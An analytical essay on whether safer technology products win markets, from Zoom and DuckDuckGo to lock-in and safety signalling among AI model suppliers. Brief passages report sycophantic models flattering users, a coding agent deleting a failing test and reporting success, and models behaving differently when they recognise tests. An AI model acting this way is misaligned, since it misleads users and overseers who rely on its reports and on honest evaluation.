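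Few customers could have discovered on their own that Zoom's claim about encryption was false. According to the FTC's complaint, 88% of Zoom's about 600,000 paying customers in July 2019 were businesses with ten or fewer employees. Businesses that small seldom have a security expert. But once researchers and journalists exposed the problems, customers could leave without much trouble. Guests need only a link to join a video meeting, so a company can change services without waiting for its clients to switch too.

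Zoom responded quickly. On April 1, 2020, its chief executive, Eric Yuan, apologised and stopped work on new features for 90 days (Windows Central, *Zoom apologizes over security and privacy issues, freezes new features*). A week later the company announced a council of security chiefs and hired Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, as an adviser (Zoom, 2020). In late October it released real end-to-end encryption to all users, after first saying that free users would not get it.

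The FTC settled its case against Zoom that November. Zoom paid no fine, but it had to set up a full security programme and have an independent assessor check the programme every two years (Morris, 2020, *Zoom settles FTC case accusing it of privacy missteps with no fine*). By then the company had made most of its fixes. It had far more to lose than a year earlier, since many of its new users could go back to another service.

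### DuckDuckGo against Google

DuckDuckGo's small share of the search market suggests that network effects are not the only thing holding safer products back. People can change search engines in seconds, and it makes no difference which one their friends use. DuckDuckGo has promised since its early years not to keep a history of its users' searches. Yet it handled about 2% of American searches in 2020, while Google handled about 89%, according to the federal court that heard the US government's antitrust case against Google.

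In the market-share formula used earlier, with no network effect, a 2% share means that the average user considers DuckDuckGo worse than Google by almost as much as its keenest fans' personal taste favors it. So either most people care little about privacy, or something outweighs it. Google's results were better for many searches, partly because Google had far more searches to learn from. Google also paid more than $26 billion in 2021, much of it to Apple, to be the default search engine on phones and browsers.

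Privacy is also hard to see. A search page looks the same whether or not the company keeps a record of the search. Even DuckDuckGo's users could be mistaken about how much privacy they had. In 2022 a researcher found that its browser let some of Microsoft's tracking code through because of a contract between the two companies. DuckDuckGo began blocking that code a few months later.

DuckDuckGo found a profitable niche, and in January 2021 it passed 100 million searches in a day for the first time. From June 2020, Google set new accounts to delete search records after 18 months, though it continued to use people's data to sell advertising. Regulators and journalists were pressing Google over privacy at the time, so there is little reason to credit DuckDuckGo with the change.

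### What the cases have in common

| Case | Users or market share | Network effect | Could buyers see the difference in safety? | The leader's safety afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | At least 95% in 1999, about 95% in 2009 | Strong, through programs | They saw attacks but could not easily compare products | Much better after 2002 |
| BlackBerry | About 20% in 2009, 0% in late 2016 | Strong, through apps | IT departments could | Apple added what companies needed |
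| Signal | 50.6 million installs in January 2021, 2.8 million in April | Very strong, through contacts | They saw the new terms but often misjudged the apps | WhatsApp had copied Signal's encryption in 2016 |
| Zoom | 10 million daily participants in December 2019, 300 million in April 2020 | Fairly weak | Only after others exposed the problems | Repaired within months |
| DuckDuckGo | About 2% of US searches in 2020 | Weak | Hardly | Google deleted some data sooner |

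The safer product never won the market, but the leader became safer in every case. Most of the improvement came from large firms that added safety to products people already used. They acted fastest when a failure was public and threatened future sales. Microsoft had web services to sell and Zoom had millions of new users to keep, whereas Google faced no comparable threat and changed much less.

Other things also affected these results. The iPhone had a touchscreen and a proper web browser, Android phones were cheap, Zoom was easy to use, and Google gave good answers. This doesn't support the idea that safety wins markets, since a selling point isn't very strong if buyers pass it over for a touchscreen. But we can't tell from the final market shares how much safety was worth. BlackBerry, for example, might have collapsed two years sooner without its reputation for security.

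The WhatsApp episode is more informative because the apps and their prices stayed much the same while people's view of WhatsApp's privacy changed. A quarter of the users in the Aarhus study cared enough to want to act on the change, but few of them left WhatsApp. This fits the tipping condition, under which nobody gains by switching alone.

A second objection is that people remember these cases because they make a good story. When a safe product wins, it usually has other advantages too, and later accounts seldom credit its safety. Firefox may be an example. When it came out in November 2004, Microsoft's Internet Explorer had around 90% of the browser market and a growing reputation for security holes. Five years later Firefox had about 30%. Security probably helped, but Firefox also had tabs and blocked pop-up advertisements. People could switch one at a time because every browser opens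 more or less the same websites. Unlike DuckDuckGo's users, they also had a problem they could see, because their computers kept getting infected.

Five cases and one counterexample can't establish a rule, and someone who started from cars, where published crash ratings helped make safety a selling point, might be more optimistic. The evidence does support the narrower conclusion that safety sells when buyers have been harmed by the lack of it, can tell which product is safer, and can switch without waiting for anyone else. Safety has rarely been enough to make up for a platform lacking the apps buyers want or the friends they want to reach.

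### How far AI models are similar

AI companies court developers much as Microsoft did, and safeguards can also put developers off. If a model refuses some legitimate requests, the developer of a medical app has to find out which ones and build a way to handle them. But developers often suffer from a model's failures too. A software company loses its own work if its coding agent deletes the wrong files, whereas someone who wrote a careless Windows program lost little when a customer's computer caught a virus. That gives AI developers a stronger reason to pay for reliable models than Anderson's argument implies.

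AI models have weak network effects between users, so choosing one is more like choosing a search engine or a meeting service than a messaging app. People stayed on WhatsApp because their contacts used it, an obstacle that AI users don't face. But DuckDuckGo's small share suggests that easy switching does little to help a product whose advantage users can't see.

It is also hard to know how safe a less popular model would be if more people used it. Like the Mac, it may look secure only because attackers focus on the market leader.

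Copying may spread safety among AI companies less effectively than it spread encryption among messaging apps. WhatsApp could adopt a precise encryption method that experts had already examined. An AI company can read how a rival trained its model to be honest, but it has to repeat the work on a different model and test whether it worked. It can also copy only the parts that customers notice, as WhatsApp did.

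The safety features of all five products were sold mainly to the people they protected. Signal's users wanted to keep their messages private, and BlackBerry's customers wanted to protect their email. If even these products had trouble winning markets, products whose safeguards mostly protect other people should have more trouble.

The biggest difference between AI and earlier platforms is that companies might not be able to correct some AI failures in time. Microsoft could leave security until version 3 because its customers could recover from the failures of versions 1 and 2. They cleaned up their computers, complained and bought the next release. Companies can likewise correct most failures of today's AI models, such as a leaked file or bad code, after customers object. But a model that helped someone start an epidemic, or that escaped its developers' control, might do its damage before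 anyone could fix the model.

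## Are AI customers locked in?

A safer AI model that arrives late can win customers only if they can still switch. Unlike WhatsApp's users, they can switch without waiting for one another, so they are held back mostly by the work they have already put into a model, such as writing instructions for it or giving it files. An insurer can leave OpenAI on its own if it is willing to redo that work.

### What could hold customers in place

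The most popular AI model could improve by learning from its users' data, which would attract more users and give existing customers a reason to stay. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) take this loop seriously but don't think such data are the main source of better models. They cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that the loop can even favour the firm that is behind if learning levels off quickly enough.

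Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, points out that individual users find it harder to leave a provider as their past conversations, saved preferences and uploaded files build up there. After two years, a chat app may have stored someone's job, their allergies and how they like their emails written. Users want chat apps to remember more. When Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, asked which feature people most wished for, long-term memory came second, after image and video generation.

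Businesses that use an API have a similar problem with their prompts, the written instructions they send to a model with each request. An insurer might spend weeks adjusting its prompts until the model reads claims correctly. Another model may respond differently to the same prompts, so the insurer would have to test them again if it switched. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, found that many large companies still ran older OpenAI models because they had adopted them early and the models "work well enough". They conclude that switching costs are rising. But they also found that large companies had moved away from fine-tuning, which means training a copy of a model on the company's own examples. This removes one obstacle to switching, because a company that leaves OpenAI can take its prompts but not its fine-tuned models.

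A company that runs many agents, for coding or other work, needs more than prompts. It also has to decide which agents to run, what each may access and what happens when a step fails. Marshall calls the software that handles this the control plane. If the model's supplier runs it, a customer that leaves has to rebuild it. In the August 2026 survey, 26% of 169 companies expected a model supplier to run their main control plane by the end of the year, and 33% expected to use a mixture of the supplier's tools and outside ones. Their most common worry about giving a supplier this control was inflexibility across models and tools, named by 28%, while only 16% named lock-in.

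Cloud and office bundles differ because the customer often hasn't chosen the AI. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 65% of large companies preferred their existing software supplier's AI product when it offered one, because they trusted the supplier, the product fitted their systems and buying it was simple. SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026) gives Menlo's estimate that ServiceNow, whose software many IT departments already run on, receives 91% of those departments' spending on AI applications.

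These bundles protect the software company more than the maker of the model inside. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) reports that Microsoft began using models from several suppliers in March 2026. Bundling a product also can't make people rely on it. In Zou's survey, 35% of users had used Microsoft's Copilot in the past month, but only 4% used it as their main assistant.

The last possible source of lock-in is the "intelligence feedback loop" that Korinek and Vipra describe, in which the company with the best model uses it to build the next one faster. If that company's lead kept growing, customers could still leave, but they wouldn't find another model as good. The loop is more plausible now than when they wrote about it in 2024, because coding agents have become much more capable.

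### What makes it easier to leave

Most models take in text and send back text, so their APIs look alike. Google and Anthropic accept requests written in OpenAI's format, so a developer who uses OpenAI can try one of their models by changing a few lines of code, though some features don't carry over. Honeywell's converter similarly helped customers move their IBM programs to Honeywell computers.

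Routing services make switching even easier. OpenRouter, the best known, gives developers access to hundreds of models through one connection. A company can send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one, and adjust the mix whenever prices or models change. According to Marshall, spending on OpenAI's models through OpenRouter passed spending on Anthropic's in the week of September 7, 2026, for the first time since February 2024. Developers who choose a routing service presumably care about flexibility more than most, so other customers probably switch more slowly.

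The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a shared standard for connecting AI models to data and software. It lets the owner of a database write one connector for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, where they might otherwise have to write a separate one for each. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, which publishes FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), offers an MCP connector for its economic data alongside its older Excel add-in.

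Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to tools and data, in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the following year. Katz and Shapiro's theory is that firms with small networks tend to favor compatibility and firms with large ones tend to resist it. That fits Anthropic, then the smaller firm, but not OpenAI. Perhaps OpenAI had too few connectors of its own to be worth protecting. MCP weakens the kind of indirect network effect that kept people on Windows, but it doesn't reduce lock-in from prompts, permissions or engineers' habits.

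Users can also transfer an assistant's memories of them to a rival. Anthropic's import tool gives them a prompt to paste into their old assistant, which lists those memories, and they paste the list into Claude. This transfers a summary rather than their full conversation history, but the summary is probably the useful part for most people.

### What businesses pay for

Payment records show whether businesses use this freedom. Ramp, which handles corporate cards and bills, tracks more than 85,000 American businesses and counts a business as an AI supplier's customer if it paid that supplier anything that month (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). In October 2026, 56.8% of Ramp's businesses paid for AI (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*). Of all Ramp's businesses, 44.8% paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid Elon Musk's SpaceXAI.

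Many businesses must have paid both leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI. The shares of businesses paying each add up to 85.4%, but only 56.8% of businesses paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% (85.4 − 56.8) of all businesses paid both. That is half of the businesses that pay for AI and nearly two thirds of Anthropic's customers. The overlap is larger if some businesses paid only SpaceXAI or another supplier.

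Okta, which makes software for signing in to work applications, studied sign-in records from more than 20,000 organisations and found that most were using more than one AI platform in June 2026. Okta benefits from this finding because its product works across suppliers, but Ramp's figures are similar.

Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses supply 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue in Ramp's data, so customer counts don't show much about where the money comes from. In a sample of 85,000, that 1% would be about 850 firms. Most are technology, finance and technical-services companies backed by venture capital. The top 1% of spenders pay a median of $10,200 per employee per month for AI, while the median firm pays $16.32. The heaviest spenders have probably built the most around their suppliers' models, but they also have the most to save by switching and plenty of engineers to do it.

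By May 2026, Anthropic led OpenAI among Ramp's customers by 41% to 39%. OpenAI then began to grow faster, and *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) concludes that companies regularly change suppliers when new models come out. The figures support a weaker conclusion, that customers can favour one supplier without leaving the other. From July to October, Anthropic's share rose from almost 44% to 44.8% and OpenAI's from around 40% to 40.6%, so neither lost customers overall. In October, Ramp's businesses increased their spending on OpenAI's models by 2.1% and on Anthropic's by 0.5%.

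Ramp's data leave out large companies that use other payment systems, and Marshall notes that many of these companies buy models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The data also leave out free tools and employees' personal accounts. They are better evidence about young technology firms than about banks or hospitals.

### Why two surveys name different leaders

Menlo Ventures has estimated each year how businesses divide their API spending. The 2024 figures come from the passage that Willison quotes, and the mid-2025 figures come from National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*. The figures for 2023 and late 2025 come from *2025*, Menlo's report for that year (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025). Menlo published its latest estimates in November 2026.

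| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 12% | 50% |
| 2024 | 24% | 34% |
| Mid-2025 | 32% | 25% |
| Late 2025 | 40% | 27% |
| 2026 | 55% | 31% |

Google rose from 7% in 2023 to 21% in late 2025, then fell to 9%.

The a16z survey by Wang and colleagues, published in January 2026, less than two months after Menlo's late-2025 figures, found that OpenAI had about 56% of large companies' spending on models. The surveyed executives expected OpenAI to have 53% in 2026, and Anthropic and Google 18% each, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*.

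The two firms surveyed different groups of companies. Wang and colleagues surveyed 100 executives at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue and excluded startups that make AI coding tools. Menlo surveyed 495 decision-makers at American companies in late 2025 and included startups' applications in its estimate. Coding was Anthropic's strongest market, so excluding startups that make coding tools left out some of its biggest customers.

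They also measured different things. Menlo counted only API spending. It asked companies what share of their AI work ran on each model, gave bigger users more weight, and checked the results against published financial figures. Wang and colleagues asked large companies about their model spending across many uses, including general chatbots and customer support, where OpenAI was ahead.

Menlo has invested in Anthropic and a16z in OpenAI, and each also found that the company it had invested in was winning. Even without distorting any answers, each could have influenced its result by choosing whom to ask and what to count. Wang and colleagues disclosed their interest and compared their results with outside data on about 1,000 companies, of which about 85% used OpenAI and nearly 55% used Anthropic. Those data support their finding that OpenAI had more large customers, but not their estimate of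 its share of spending. It seems that in early 2026 OpenAI led among big established companies, while Anthropic led among software firms that used models heavily.

Customers may rarely switch AI suppliers, even though market shares change quickly. Menlo's figures show OpenAI losing almost half its share in two years, but Menlo's mid-2025 survey found that only 11% of teams had recently changed suppliers. Both can be true in a market that grows this fast. If API spending grew 5.4-fold over the last year, as Menlo's total for business AI did, Google's API revenue would have more than doubled while its share fell from 21% to 9%. Most of the shift in shares may therefore come from new work going to a different supplier while old work stays where it was. A safer newcomer could still gain share this way, as long as the market keeps growing.

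### What individual users do

In June 2026 Zou surveyed 1,999 American adults who used AI assistants, and weighted their answers to match the age and education of AI users in general. The table shows the share who had used each assistant in the past month, the share who used it for most of their tasks, and its share as the main assistant for coding.

| Assistant | Used in past month | Main assistant | Main assistant for coding |
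|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 86% | 58% | 39% |
| Gemini | 77% | 25% | 15% |
| Claude | 34% | 7% | 33% |

Nearly as many people use Gemini as ChatGPT, but more than twice as many make ChatGPT their main assistant. Four in five users have tried a second assistant, but only about 43% choose different main assistants for different tasks. People whose main assistant is Claude are the most likely to do this, at 51%, and those whose main assistant is Gemini are the least likely, at 38%.

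Awan and colleagues surveyed a more enthusiastic group in late 2025. They received 388 responses, mostly through Reddit and professional networks. For their main comparisons they used a later group of 237, about 80% of whom used AI daily or almost daily. Many were programmers or students. Of the 170 who gave complete answers about which assistants they used, 82.4% had used at least two in the past six months and 52.9% at least three. Most people who changed their main assistant had left ChatGPT, including 11 of the 14 who moved to Claude and 18 of the 21 who moved to Gemini.

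Awan and colleagues' results leave room to doubt their conclusion that switching costs are negligible. The researchers asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25%. Only 20% said they would switch to a competitor, while 43% would pay the higher price and the rest would choose a cheaper plan or give up AI tools. People whose first assistant was ChatGPT also rated it 4.16 out of 5, compared with 2.82 among those who had started with another one. Habit may explain the difference, or people who had already tried another assistant may have been harder to please.

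People who try several assistants can discover that one is better. But while four in five had tried a second assistant, only 43% relied on more than one, which suggests that people who try a safer assistant often won't use it much.

### Why the market could still tip

Korinek and Vipra argue that the AI market could tip even if customers aren't locked in today. They compare AI with the online platforms of the early 2000s, many of which went through years of fierce competition and heavy losses before one or a few survivors took the market. The cost of building a leading model keeps rising, so a market of a given size can support fewer companies. But the market is also growing, and they consider it unclear whether costs or the market will grow faster.

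Menlo's figures since then fit part of this argument. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together had 69% of API spending in 2023, 88% in late 2025 and 95% in 2026. But the leader changed in that time, and OpenAI regained some of its share after mid-2025 even as Anthropic pulled ahead. The market has become more concentrated without tipping to one company. Deedy Das, a partner at Menlo, has said that no company's lead is permanent because new models keep appearing.

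A company founded on safety today would still find it much harder to join the leaders than Anthropic did. SpaceXAI's share of Ramp's businesses rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in one month, so a newcomer can break in. But Kharazian credits SpaceXAI with an "immense" advantage in computing power.

Besanson describes another way for a model's maker to gain control. Anthropic sells Claude to companies that make coding tools, and its own Claude Code competes with them. It could in principle give those companies a slower or more limited service than it gives itself. Economists call this vertical foreclosure. In Besanson's model, one supplier sells access to several rival applications and also runs its own. The supplier chooses a service quality for its own application and a quality q for the rivals. The difference between the two is

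gap = [αms(1 − s + r) − pρη/q] / γ.

The first term in the brackets is what the supplier gains by treating rivals worse. It depends on how much an application's quality comes from the model (α), the profit on each sale of the supplier's own application (m), that application's market share (s) and each rival's share (r). The second term is the access revenue the supplier risks losing, which depends on the access price (p), the chance that a rival stays a customer (ρ) and how strongly that chance responds to service quality (η). The last symbol, γ, measures how quickly better service becomes more expensive to provide.

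With the invented values α = 0.6, m = 2, s = 0.5, r = 0.1, p = 0.5, ρ = 0.65, η = 0.4 and γ = 0.4, the supplier does best by giving its own application a quality of 0.75 and its rivals 0.5, a gap of 0.25. If rivals become twice as ready to leave (η = 0.8), the gap shrinks to about 0.015. Routing services make rivals readier to leave, and Besanson accepts that they weaken the case for foreclosure. The model also has only one supplier, whereas the makers of coding tools can choose from at least three.

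Besanson's ratings of real companies rest partly on judgement, but they usefully distinguish between markets. He rates Anthropic's risk of foreclosure as low in consumer products and higher in coding agents for businesses. Besanson also considers suppliers that keep their strongest model for selected partners, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Holding back a dangerous model can be a safeguard, but it also gives the chosen partners something their competitors can't buy. A regulator would therefore have trouble telling whether the supplier was being cautious or favouring its partners.

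### Chat apps, coding agents and APIs

ChatGPT is the most popular chat app, but its users are only weakly locked in. Leaving costs little money and doesn't require anyone else to leave, so ChatGPT's lead rests mainly on habit, familiarity and, increasingly, its memory of users. OpenAI hopes that lead will spread to workplaces, and its *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) describes its more than 800 million weekly users as a "flywheel" for business adoption. Yet Anthropic passed OpenAI among Ramp's businesses with a small fraction of OpenAI's consumer following. A safer chat app could plausibly become many people's second choice, as Signal did, but becoming their first would take longer.

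Coding agents are harder to leave, though their customers have already moved more than once. GitHub Copilot came first and had Microsoft behind it. Tully and colleagues explain that Cursor, a startup, took many of Copilot's users by adding features faster and letting programmers choose their own model, including a better version of Claude as soon as it came out. Yearly spending on the model makers' own agents, such as Claude Code, then grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year. By Menlo's figures, that raised their share of the coding market from roughly a quarter to 71%. Large companies moved more slowly, and GitHub Copilot was still their most popular coding tool in the a16z survey.

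That last shift may be the one that endures, because Claude Code is built around Claude in a way that Cursor never was. In Marshall's survey, companies that tried a supplier's tools did not always build on them. Of the 75 companies that used OpenAI's agent platform, 69% made it their main platform, compared with 38% of the 45 that used Anthropic's. The ranking is unreliable, because both the leading platform and the sample changed from month to month. But companies that put their permissions and procedures into one supplier's control plane will find it expensive to move them, so a safer coding agent would have a better chance of winning these companies before they commit to another supplier's.

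API customers are the least locked in, especially those that use open-weight models, which many hosting companies can run. In late 2025 Meta's Llama was the open-weight model American businesses used most, and Chinese models made up only about a tenth of those businesses' open-weight use. By September 2026 Chinese models received 89% of what those businesses spent on open-weight models, and Llama received 7%, according to 岳. Customers of Claude or GPT have more prompts and features to adjust, but they can still move new work within days. Easy switching helps a safer model only when buyers prefer that model. If a safeguard annoys them, they can take their next project to a less careful supplier just as quickly.

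## Do buyers want safer models, and can they tell which are safer?

Most businesses that buy AI can use a different supplier for their next project, so it matters what they look for in a model. In Menlo Ventures' 2024 survey, as quoted by Willison, security and safety was the most common reason for changing models (46%), closely followed by price (44%), performance (42%) and expanded capabilities (41%). Companies could evidently give several answers, so the survey doesn't show how much performance they would give up for safety. The quoted passage also describes some companies moving from OpenAI's GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when Claude became the strongest model available.

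Two years later Menlo Ventures concluded from spending data that, for now, "money follows capability". The companies that build the leading models received 69% of what businesses spent on using AI in 2026, up from 50% a year earlier. Kharazian finds a similar pattern in Ramp's payment records, where Anthropic's and OpenAI's most advanced models accounted for 69.5% of spending in October 2026, although both companies also sell cheaper ones.

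These figures are consistent with a demand for safety, because the strongest models may also be the most reliable. A company that pays extra for a coding agent that never deletes the wrong files is buying both capability and safety. But they provide no evidence that many buyers choose a weaker model because it is safer.

### What people want as citizens and as customers

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey experiment in which 14,239 people chose between proposals for regulating AI whose details varied at random. They were 12.5 percentage points more likely to pick a proposal if its aim was safety. The effect was about 1 point in one country and 22 points in another.

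The same people may still not buy safer products, even when they have good reason to vote for a law requiring them. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 a month per user, and each user who adopts it prevents $3 of harm that would have been spread evenly across a million users. If the law makes all of them adopt it, each pays $1 and avoids $3 of harm. Someone who buys it alone pays $1 and avoids three millionths of a dollar of harm, so they have no financial reason to buy it.

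People will pay more to protect themselves. In a privacy experiment in Zou's survey of American AI users, each person made six choices between two hypothetical subscriptions, with the option of taking neither. The subscriptions differed in price, whether humans reviewed conversations, whether the company trained models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Judging by their choices, users would pay $11.20 a month to avoid human review, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to avoid training. For highly sensitive tasks, they would pay $15.24 to avoid human review.

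These payments are hypothetical. In practice, more than 80% of users were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Part of the reason seems to be that about 60% didn't know whether their assistant's maker trained on their conversations. Those who knew used more protective tools, such as temporary chats, and knowing made about twice as much difference as an extra point of concern on a five-point scale.

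Zou's results also suggest that protecting the public can put customers off. An AI company that wants to catch fraudsters may need its staff to read suspicious conversations, and human review is what users would pay most to avoid.

Trust doesn't automatically bring in customers either. Of the 592 people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT for trust, 59% put Claude higher, yet only 7% of all users made Claude their main assistant. This is partly because trust in Claude is concentrated among people who already use it. Among its users, 76% ranked it as one of their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of people who had heard of it but didn't use it. Zou notes that the survey can't show whether using Claude builds trust or people who trust it are more likely to start using it.

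*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of what people want AI agents to do for them, asked what they would pay for an agent. People who trusted AI more were more likely to say they would pay something, with odds ratios of 1.45 for a single payment and 1.52 for a monthly one. But among those willing to pay, trust had no significant effect on the amount. If this also holds for trust in a particular company, a reputation for safety might win that company more customers without letting it charge them more.

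A better test would use real money. In *PRISM-X* (2026), participants talked to four models and bid for a weekly subscription to each. The researchers then picked one model at random and sold a subscription to it at cost to anyone who had bid at least that much. A bid couldn't change the price, so participants had no reason to misstate what the model was worth to them. The study tested personalised models, but researchers could use the same auction to compare two models that differ only in honesty or in how well they prevent misuse.

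### When users prefer the less aligned answer

People who ask for advice after a quarrel may enjoy hearing that they were right, but a sycophantic model, which flatters its users or agrees with them too readily, is less honest and so less aligned. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 Reddit forum posts whose readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

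The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. The researchers also varied how human the reply sounded in the first experiment, and in the second they varied whether they told participants that a person or an AI had written it. In the third, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a model for eight turns. The table shows the effect of sycophancy in points on a seven-point scale.

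| Participants' rating | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, stated author varied | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants in the live chat also had more trust in the sycophantic model's competence and integrity. Many described sycophantic models as "objective" or "honest". Users who want an honest adviser may therefore pick a flattering one by mistake. AI companies train models partly on users' ratings, so a company that follows those ratings closely can make its model less honest without meaning to.

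The experiments probably overstate the advantage of flattery. The less flattering model always disapproved of what participants had done, whereas a tactful model could be honest without sounding judgmental. The researchers also relied on participants saying they would come back, and didn't check whether they did. People can also object to flattery when it becomes obvious. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because users complained about how much it flattered them. A programmer who is told that broken code is excellent will discover the problem when the code runs. Flattery is most likely to win customers in personal advice, where it is harder to show that the model is wrong.

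### How careful makers can disappear

Buyers who want a safer model still have to recognise one. If they can't, careful makers may leave the market, as the owners of good cars do in Akerlof's used-car example, where only bad cars, or "lemons", remain.

Suppose half of all AI models come from careful makers and half from careless ones. A careful maker's model is worth $100 a month to a buyer and costs $85 a month to provide, while a careless maker's is worth $60 and costs $50. If buyers could tell the models apart, careful makers could charge up to $100 and make a profit. But buyers can't, so they will pay no more than the average value, $80. A careful maker would lose at least $5 a month on every customer, so it has to leave the market or become careless. Buyers then expect only careless models and pay no more than $60, even though they would have paid enough to cover a careful maker's costs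 if they could have identified its model.

The outcome depends on the initial share of makers who are careful, q. Buyers will pay up to 60 + 40q dollars, which covers the careful makers' costs only when q is at least 62.5%.

An imperfect test can keep careful makers in this market. Suppose every careful model passes, but so do a quarter of careless ones. Then 80% of the models that pass are careful, and buyers will pay up to $92 for one, which is enough for careful makers to stay. If three quarters of careless models pass, only 57% of passing models are careful, and buyers will pay at most about $83, which is too little. With these numbers, at least 40% of careless models must fail the test for careful makers to stay.

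In Akerlof's used-car market, sellers know which cars are bad, but an AI company may not know how well aligned its own model is. Reputation can also help, because AI companies sell to the same customers every month and lose business if those customers are disappointed. This works well for faults that customers notice. For example, an insurer will find out within a week if its model misreads one claim in 20.

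Alignment is harder to judge because the worst failures can be rare. Suppose a badly aligned model does something seriously harmful once in 100,000 tasks and a well-aligned one does so once in a million. A company that runs 20,000 tasks a year has an 82% chance of seeing no such failure from the badly aligned model and a 98% chance from the well-aligned one. If the company was initially 50% confident that it had bought the well-aligned model, a year without such a failure should raise its confidence to only 54%. At least for rare failures, alignment is therefore a credence good, meaning one whose quality buyers can't easily judge even after using it.

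Customers may also miss failures. A coding agent that deletes a failing test and reports success will seem to have fixed the fault until someone checks. Some models can recognise when they are being tested, so a model that behaves well in a trial may behave worse in ordinary work. The supplier sees far more tasks than any one customer, so it is more likely to notice a pattern of failures.

### What buyers can look up

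Developers publish a system card, also called a model card, with most major new models. The card describes tests of the model, often including whether it refuses dangerous requests, whether hidden instructions can hijack it, and whether it deceives its users. Gertz and Kilcrease point out in *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) that these cards follow no common standard and seem to be written mainly for AI developers. A purchasing department would struggle to use them to compare two claims-processing programs, which might even run on the same model.

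Outside evaluators have the advantage of not selling the models they test. The best known include METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, and Epoch AI, which compares models' abilities. Gertz and Kilcrease consider these evaluators' work aimed more at researchers than at business customers. Much of the work also measures a model's abilities, and a buyer can learn little from it about whether the model will misuse them.

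Safety indexes are easier to read. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, asks experts to give companies letter grades. In its July 2025 index, Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI got a C and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, got a D. The grades mostly reflect companies' policies and preparations, so an accounting firm can't use them to tell which assistant will leak its client list.

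Security certificates are more familiar to purchasing departments. For a SOC 2 report, an independent auditor checks how a supplier protects customer data. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and ISO 42001 is one for managing AI systems. A company can meet all three and still sell a model that flatters users or invents invoice numbers.

| What buyers can consult | Reliability and security | Preventing misuse | Alignment | Company conduct |
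|---|---|---|---|---|
| System cards | Partly | Yes, by the developer's own tests | Partly | A little |
| METR and Epoch AI | Mostly ability | Some tests of dangerous abilities | A little | A little |
| Future of Life Institute's index | A little | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Security certificates | Security of data | No | No | Management procedures |

Certificates are the easiest of these for a buyer to use, but they cover the least of a model's behaviour. They also set a minimum without ranking the suppliers that meet it, so once every leading supplier has a SOC 2 report, the report no longer helps the safest one stand out. Gertz and Kilcrease conclude that businesses looking for safe AI may buy a riskier system than they wanted without knowing it, or may buy nothing.

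### Grok's growth after its scandals

A few safety failures have been obvious. In July 2025 Grok praised Adolf Hitler on X, Elon Musk's social network. Around the end of that year, people used it to make sexualised images of real women and of children. xAI promised to improve, but IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation still found explicit images on its platform in June. In November, Virginia and Oregon were suing X and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, over weak safeguards and misleading claims. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits* (2026) cites a study's estimate of more than 20,000 sexualised images of children.

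xAI kept gaining both business customers and consumers. Ramp's *Business AI adoption grew 2% in July* reports that the share of Ramp's businesses paying xAI rose from 0.6% to 1.5% in the month of the Hitler posts, when xAI also released a much stronger model. By October 2026 the company, now called SpaceXAI, had 6.3%, about ten times its share before the posts. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (2026) reports that monthly users of Grok's features grew from about 89 million at the end of 2025 to 117 million three months later, while the image scandal was in the news.

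By October, more than 800,000 people or businesses were paying for the agent Grok Bot each week, twice as many as a month earlier, according to SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell (凤凰网, *SpaceX联手英伟达等130多家公司，部署并改进Grok AI系统*, 2026). SpaceX has also begun to build an ecosystem around Grok, with more than 130 early partners, including software companies that connect Grok to their products and consultants who install it for businesses (Kovar, *SpaceX Launches Grok AI Partner Program*, 2026).

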